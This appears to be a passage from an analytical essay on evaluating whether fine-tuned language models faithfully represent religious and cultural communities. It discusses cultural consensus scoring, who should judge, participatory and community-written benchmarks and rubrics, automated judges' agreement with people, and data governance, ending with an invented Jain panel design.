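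They also analysed the people and the models separately, then compared the two sets of shared answers and how strongly each side agreed:

| Subject | Shared answers that match, five ethnically diverse countries | Shared answers that match, five more homogeneous countries | Agreement among models, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | Stronger |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | Stronger |
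| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | Stronger |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | Weaker, especially in the homogeneous countries |

On religion, the models gave the right answers but exaggerated the consensus, while on science they agreed with each other on answers that mostly differed from people's. The comparison of agreement is weak, though, because the 60 rows of model data came from giving six prompts to each of ten models, five of them from the Qwen family, and so are far from 60 independent informants. The competence score is also flawed because it ignores whether an informant's weight is positive or negative. A model that reliably gave the opposite of the majority's answers could score as well as one that agreed with the majority.

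I would worry more about the questions, if the aim is to measure knowledge.

Romney and colleagues designed the method for shared beliefs, "not idiosyncratic preferences", but much of the World Values Survey is about preferences. For example, "How important is God in your life?" has no shared correct answer that a well-informed Armenian would know and an ill-informed one would have to guess. A better question for this method would be "Would people in your parish disapprove of a couple who live together before marriage?", because parishioners can answer it correctly even if they don't disapprove themselves.

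The method therefore measures knowledge of shared norms, not personal values. Dressler, Balieiro and dos Santos (2018), working in Brazil, use a separate measure, cultural consonance, for how closely people's own beliefs and behaviour follow the shared model. A language model with a competence of 0.9 gives accurate answers about what members expect of one another, but its answers about what they privately think or do may be quite wrong.

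### Who should judge

Deciding who counts as an insider is difficult, as George Chryssides remarks in the Religious Studies Project's *The Insider/Outsider Problem* (2022). A publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's for a later volume of essays calls the division into insiders and outsiders "unduly simplistic", because religious movements have many kinds of stakeholder whose testimony needs weighing. Who should judge the model depends on what its developer claims.

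Clergy are well placed to say whether a model gives the current teaching, and scholars can say whether it reports the canon correctly, even if they don't belong to the religion. Neither group is a good guide to what lay members think. Priests, for example, hear only from the members who choose to talk to them. As in Boster's study of manioc gardens, the people who know most about a subject may not be the ones with titles.

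Lay judges need to include less committed members. A panel recruited after Sunday Mass would be mostly weekly attenders and would probably get the majority view on ordaining women wrong. Dissenters are especially useful because they can tell whether the model gives their own reasons or an opponent's version of them. A loyal Catholic might accept a weak argument for the pill as exactly what dissenters say.

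Former members are the most disputed choice of people to ask. The sociologist Bryan Wilson thought that neither scholars nor courts could readily treat them as reliable witnesses, because they need to justify leaving. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, a psychologist of religion, replied that former members of several violent movements had described them more accurately than sympathetic academics did. Former members know the customs and have little reason to flatter the group, but some have reason to disparage it, and their knowledge goes out of date. It seems sensible to check their objections but leave their votes out of any score for how well the model represents present members.

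Whoever the judges are, the developer should report each group's verdict separately. Here is an invented result in which judges say whether each answer is a fair statement of what Catholics think:

| Judges | Accept real members' answers | Accept the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Priests | 60% | 92% |
| Weekly Mass-goers | 80% | 85% |
| Other Catholics | 85% | 60% |
| Average | 75% | 79% |

Going by the average, the model represents the views of Catholics slightly better than Catholics themselves do. The separate rows suggest that the model has learned Catholic teaching and that the priests prefer its answers to those of their parishioners.

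Some researchers avoid such disputes by choosing measures that don't require anyone to take a side. Wingate and colleagues counted any mention of religion, partly because they didn't want to settle differences within faiths. That is reasonable for studying whether religion is left out, but it can't support a claim that a model represents anyone's views faithfully.

A language model is a faster and cheaper judge than a panel of members, but its agreement with people can vary by language. Atif and colleagues compared two models' marking of answers on Islamic law with that of human markers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agreement with the humans was 0.73 in English but only 0.46 in Arabic, so they used GPT-4o, which agreed more closely with the human markers. Both models are old, and marking an answer against a written key is easier than deciding whether a community would recognise it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic*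 (2026) takes up the harder task, testing whether giving a model judge a demographic profile moves its judgments closer to the group's real spread of judgments or further away. If the judge and the fine-tuned model share a base model, they may well share stereotypes too, and the judge will then accept stereotyped answers that actual Catholics, for example, might not recognise.

Human panels answer only the questions the developer thought to ask. If members write the criteria themselves, they can add questions that an outsider would have missed.

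## Letting the community set the test

In participatory validation, members of a group help decide what counts as a faithful answer, and also judge whether the model gives one. This gives them a chance to change the test or object to it, which a panel asked only to score outputs would not have. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) wanted to build a benchmark for programs that generate images from text, using a long list of cultural elements such as food, clothing and festivals. They took the list to three online workshops with 34 people. Participants added things that researchers had overlooked, including gait, hairstyles and tribal marks. But some, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against any universal test of culture, and the researchers dropped the benchmark.

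None of the four projects most relevant to this approach tested a model fine-tuned on a tradition's texts. Three tested image generators, and the fourth began with chatbots that give health advice. Applying their work to a fine-tuned model is therefore an inference. It is safer to carry over their procedures, such as how to recruit people and draw up criteria, than their results, because a picture of the wrong kind of boat is easier to spot than a wrong account of why Jains fast.

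### Whom to ask, and what counts as faithful

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, deliberately didn't tell participants what a "good representation" was. They held workshops of about four hours with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local research partners advised on which differences mattered in each country, since Hindus are a minority in Pakistan but not in India. Before the workshop, participants wrote prompts based on their own lives and commented privately on the resulting images, and then they compared their comments as a group.

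They turned out to use five standards. The last column below extends these to text and isn't in the paper:

| Standard | Example from the workshops | Possible fault in a model of Polish Catholics |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape | It misquotes the Catechism |
| Missingness | Sri Lanka, an island, has no beaches | Its advice on grief never mentions prayers for the dead |
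| Specificity | A sari looks northern Indian, not Marathi | It gives Poles the customs of an American parish |
| Coherence | Women wear jewellery at the Press Club, where they go to protest | A persona never misses Mass but hasn't heard of Lent |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard | Devout people are always badly educated |

The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a thick one explains whether the person was flirting, conspiring or joking. A fixed answer key works for the Lotus Tower because there is only one Lotus Tower. The other standards need judges who know the place, and even they sometimes struggled to explain what was wrong beyond saying "there's a vibe".

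Participants also learned from each other. Those in Pakistan discovered that they celebrated the festival of Nauroz quite differently, and one had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. They argued about images of women in traditional dress, which one participant defended as typical. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society, in effect asking for the right spread of answers. Discussion can bring out such points, but a confident speaker can also sway everyone else, which is a good reason to collect private judgments first, as Qadri and colleagues did.

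This kind of deliberation has a short history in AI. In STELA (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues held focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States to draw up rules for how a chatbot should behave. Those rules cover how a chatbot treats people but not whether it can speak for them, which is the question when a model is said to represent a group.

### Scenarios from the people who face them

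Samiksha is an Indian project that lets likely users write the test questions. Its partners are Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, which pays people in India to produce language data. For the pilot, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues interviewed five health organisations about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2025). They grouped the topics into eight themes and a catch-all category. Fifteen paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions.

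One of the example questions was "I have low BP. Can I fast for Shivratri?" Another came from a woman who wanted to change gynaecologists without making things awkward, because hers told her mother everything. A medical exam is unlikely to include either question. Both involve medicine, but the first also involves religious duty and the second family loyalty, which an outsider writing a test might well have left out.

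The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes a woman who tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the domestic violence law. A better answer, based on a helpline counsellor's experience, offers a confidential number where she can speak her own language. Another explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him. The chatbot's reply would pass a test of legal knowledge, but it ignores half of what she asked for.

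The pilot also shows how organisers can influence a panel by accident. After workers saw an example about snakebite, several wrote questions about rat bites. A developer who showed Catholics a sample question about contraception would probably get back a test dominated by sexual ethics. Workers also adapted 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs into each language, but many made little sense outside the original conversation, and the researchers left them out of the evaluation.

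Sharing a language doesn't make people one community, either. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) expanded the project to 23,785 questions in 11 languages, covering health, finance, law and education. Some models answered Indian Bengali speakers as if they lived in Bangladesh, recommending its payment services or citing its labour law.

### Turning discussion into a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking answers. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) developed rubrics with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Researchers from these communities chose two objects for each one. In hour-long workshops, participants said which images could represent an object to the public and why, then listed what mattered most.

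The researchers turned this into five to ten yes-or-no criteria per object. A guide cane, for example, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. An image passes only if it meets every criterion.

The researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics to compare with the communities' own. Its rubric for a braille notetaker required a display "for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was much closer to the community's. Members' help therefore matters most where the model's knowledge is weakest, and a developer can't tell where that is without asking some members.

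Blind participants also preferred images of notetakers with braille keyboards, although many real notetakers have QWERTY keyboards. They wanted the images to emphasise touch and to support campaigns for public funding of accessible technology. A community can reasonably make that choice about how it is portrayed. Its members have good authority to decide which questions matter and how they want others to describe them, but they can't overrule a survey result, such as Pew's on contraception.

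Johnson and colleagues found that the finished rubrics matched participants' majority verdicts on over 80% of images. They acknowledge that this is a generous test, because participants had seen the same images when they supplied the criteria. A developer should set some scenarios aside for this check.

### Scoring by people and by programs

To see whether a program could take over the marking, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 50 new images of each object. They compared its verdicts with those of the researcher who had run the relevant workshops. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher:

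| Object | Researcher passed | GPT-4o passed | GPT-4o agreed with researcher | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

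GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 78% to 88% of the time, but the guide cane was the only object on which it beat a baseline of rejecting every image. That baseline was hard to beat because most of the images were bad. When GPT-4o passed an image of a braille notetaker, the researcher agreed only about a quarter of the time.

The judge's accuracy depended on the criterion. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether the dots formed valid braille. An image has to meet every criterion, so a judge that is right 95% of the time on each of eight criteria, with independent errors, will pass a perfect image only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

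No participant marked these new images, so the results show how well GPT-4o followed a researcher's reading of the rubric, not how well it matched the community. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one would probably read braille better but would need the same check.

In the Samiksha pilot, people and two automated judges scored the same answers from three chatbots. The automated judges' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. This second correlation was low partly because the automated judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, so their scores varied little. People were stricter about missing information and clumsy language.

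The scoring method also affects how people rank models. In the larger project, native speakers ranked GPT-5 last of 14 models when they scored one answer at a time, but second when they chose between two answers. Automated judges ranked it first with both methods. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and treat it as a fundamental disagreement between people and automated judges. The pairwise result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how people were asked. The single-answer scores were also close together, with only 0.25 points between first and last on a scale from 1 to 3. A panel should therefore choose its scoring method before seeing any results, and preferably use both.

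Bhat and colleagues also gave two judges examples of ratings on which two people had fully agreed. One judge's ranking then moved much closer to people's, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth. This seems a sensible way to extend a panel's work to more answers. But examples chosen for agreement can't teach a program how to mark questions on which members disagree.

### Keeping the disagreement

After dropping their benchmark, Kiden and colleagues tried a more open procedure in eight countries. Each evaluator wrote a short statement of who they were. Before seeing any images, they also wrote what they expected the images to include and leave out. They then scored images from Google's Gemini and discussed them in groups of about three, each including a researcher from that country. The whole project involved 59 people from 19 countries, apparently including nine of the researchers.

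One image showed a person in Switzerland wearing lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, but the only Swiss German gave it 1 because the lederhosen were Bavarian. A majority vote would have passed the image, even though the dissenter was the one who recognized the error. In the Nigerian group, two men were pleased with an image that the only woman found demeaning. She was also the only one of the three still living in Nigeria.

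Kiden and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The Pakistani group averaged 0.53 and the Nigerian group −0.06. Agreement was relatively high within the Pakistani and Irish groups, which both consisted of women of similar age. High agreement can therefore mean that the answer is clear or that the panel is too narrow, so a developer who reports it should also report who was on the panel.

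How to handle a disagreement depends on the reason for it. The lederhosen question has a factual answer that somebody can look up. If two branches of a religion give different rulings, each needs its own answer key, as the schools of Islamic law do. If members simply have different preferences, the developer should report how they split.

Johnson and colleagues dropped criteria that participants disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this can reproduce dominant views. Dropping a disputed criterion about a cane makes little difference, but dropping disputed questions about a religion could remove the ones that most distinguish one branch from another, as happened with the Protestant part of FaithfulBench.

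### Members as trainers

Members can also help build the model, before there is anything to test. *Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a collaboration between the company Gooey.AI and Goethe-Institut India, a branch of the German cultural institute, in which artists helped create datasets and fine-tune image models. In October 2025, participants in Bangalore, Delhi and Pune trained models on their own aesthetic styles. According to the organisers' *Beyond Bias Promptathons*, participants valued having more control over authorship and how the images looked. *Democratising AI through Culture* (2025) describes a similar workshop in Seoul, where participants trained LoRA adapters on everyday pictures of the city to counter the usual AI-generated skyline.

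*Beyond Bias* proposes judging such systems by cultural integrity, participation and agency, and interpretive capacity. The participation and agency criterion concerns how people made the model, so a model could do very well on it and still be unfaithful. An artist is also in a much stronger position to judge a model of her own style than any single Catholic is to judge a model of Catholicism.

### Who may refuse

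A test has little effect unless someone can act on a bad result. In most of these projects, that power stayed with the researchers and the companies that made the models. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' study raised this issue themselves, worrying that communities would lose control of shared cultural data. One suggested that a model should decline to depict a community that hadn't given permission.

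Indigenous peoples have developed this idea furthest. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. (Wen and colleagues' benchmark of Reddit reactions, also called CARE, is unrelated.) The principles respond to the open-data movement, which focused mainly on whether people could find and reuse data, and much less on whether the people it came from had agreed or would benefit.

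Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, puts similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and turned down outside companies that asked for them. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which makes the broadcaster a caretaker of the data and requires that its use benefit Māori. Speech recognition is very different from a model of values, but the example shows that a community organisation can build a useful system without giving its data to outside companies.

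A community could refuse to let a developer use its texts, release the fine-tuned model, or claim that the model represents the community. Copyright does little to resolve these questions, since anyone can use old translations such as Müller's. Using recordings of elders, or rituals that only initiates may hear, raises stronger objections, and a developer should find out about them before training. A developer can withdraw a whole LoRA adapter by deleting a file, but removing one person's words from it generally requires retraining it.

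A community's decision to allow or refuse a model doesn't show whether the model is accurate. The community might refuse an accurate model because it doesn't want strangers asking a machine about its funerals, or it might sign an agreement allowing an inaccurate one.

Who has the power to refuse a model should also depend on what the model is claimed to represent. Bishops can reasonably withhold approval from a model said to give church teaching. If they could also block a model of lay opinion, they could suppress the fact that most lay people disagree with them. The CARE Principles were a response to outsiders taking data from Indigenous peoples, so they apply less easily to a large church with power over its own members.

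### Criticism of participation

The panels in these studies were small, and mostly came from the researchers' own networks or those of their partners. That matters less for writing a test than for scoring it. Suppose a share p of members would raise some concern. The chance that a random panel of n people includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of members share a concern, the chance that at least one person in the group shares it is 57% with eight people, the size of the Kerala group, and 96% with 30. But 30 people can't show how common the concern is, because the margin of error on a percentage is about 18 points. A small panel can therefore find out what to ask, but a larger sample should do the scoring. Neither calculation holds if people with the concern never volunteer, so organisers need to recruit beyond their contacts.

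Leaders and professionals can easily dominate the process. Of the 34 people in Kiden and colleagues' workshops, 29 described themselves as experts. The organisations that Samiksha consulted chose their own representatives. According to the Goethe-Institut, the Beyond Bias project's manifesto began with roundtables of 24 institutions and a series of workshops for practitioners. One of Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani participants said that officials would want whitewashed images while "we want to have stray cats". Limiting the number of office-holders and using secret ballots would help. Neither protects members who are afraid to be seen taking part, so organisers should also offer private interviews.

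A more basic criticism is that companies can present consultation as endorsement. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and only the last involves a lasting relationship in which people gain some power. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation can be co-opted in a similar way. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their one-off workshops were consultation. The workshops still improved their rubrics, so consultation is worth having, but a developer shouldn't say that a community "validated" a model if the community had no way to publish its objections or withdraw its name.

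Cost is less of an obstacle than it may seem, though partly because some contributors were paid little or nothing. Samiksha's pilot paid 10 rupees per question, or 8,100 rupees (under $100) for all 810. The health organisations received nothing for their time. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, which is under £5. Training and coordination probably cost much more than these payments. Johnson and colleagues suggest saving effort by having members correct a model-drafted rubric. But a draft can steer people, as the snakebite example did, so members should write down their own criteria before seeing it.

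Scores from different communities are also hard to compare, because some panels are stricter than others. Ugandan evaluators found 60% of the images of their country demeaning and Nigerian evaluators found 3%, but this doesn't establish that Gemini treats Nigeria 20 times better than Uganda. Swiss evaluators called every image stereotyped but none demeaning, because the images resembled the idealised picture that Switzerland promotes to tourists. Comparing two models within one community is much safer. Measuring each model against genuine members' answers, as in an endorsement test, also helps account for differences in strictness.

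### A panel for one community

In this invented example, a developer wants to fine-tune an advice chatbot on the magazine, sermons and forum posts of an association of 12,000 Jains. The association has 7,000 Shvetambaras who worship images, 2,000 Sthanakvasis (Shvetambaras who don't) and 3,000 Digambaras. The developer wants to claim that the model advises as ordinary members of all three branches would.

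The organisers choose ten people from each branch by lottery, reserving places for women, younger people and those who rarely attend. At most two of the ten hold religious or official positions. The panel first decides whether the developer may use the texts at all, and anyone who wrote forum posts can withhold their own.

Panellists privately write down what they would expect from good advice, then discuss it. Each writes four scenarios, such as a wedding caterer who wants to use potatoes (many observant Jains avoid root vegetables) or an invitation to the consecration of a temple image. The panel cuts the 120 scenarios to 80 and writes up to eight criteria for each. A criterion counts as shared if at least eight of the ten panellists in every branch accept it in a secret vote. Otherwise, each branch keeps its own version. The developer sees none of this until the model is finished.

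A separate group of 300 members, 100 from each branch, scores 320 answers, one for each of the 80 scenarios from each of four sources: the fine-tuned model, the prompted baseline, real members and outsiders imitating members. If five people from each branch score every answer, each person scores 16 answers, for a total of 4,800 scores. Each branch gives each source 400 scores, but each person tends to be consistently strict or lenient. If the correlation between one person's scores for the same source is 0.2, the 400 scores give about as much information as 250 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 6 points.

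**Deciding.** Before scoring begins, the association and the developer agree that the model must come within 10 points of real members' answers in every branch, and must beat the prompted baseline and the outsiders. Suppose the judges accept these shares of answers:

| Branch | Real members | Fine-tuned model | Prompted baseline | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-worshipping Shvetambaras | 84% | 81% | 70% | 66% |
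| Sthanakvasis | 82% | 58% | 60% | 57% |
| Digambaras | 83% | 76% | 64% | 61% |

When the results are weighted by membership, the model is only 7.5 points behind real members, so it would have passed on a single overall score. Among Sthanakvasis, it is 24 points behind and no better than the baseline. Under the agreement, the developer can limit the claim to the other two branches, or collect more Sthanakvasi writing and return with a new model and new scenarios. If the developer releases the chatbot as "Jain" anyway, the panel publishes its results and the association withdraws its name.

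Panel sessions would take nine hours per person and scoring would take each scorer an hour and a half, for a total of 720 hours of members' time. At $25 an hour, that comes to $18,000, before paying anyone to organise the test.
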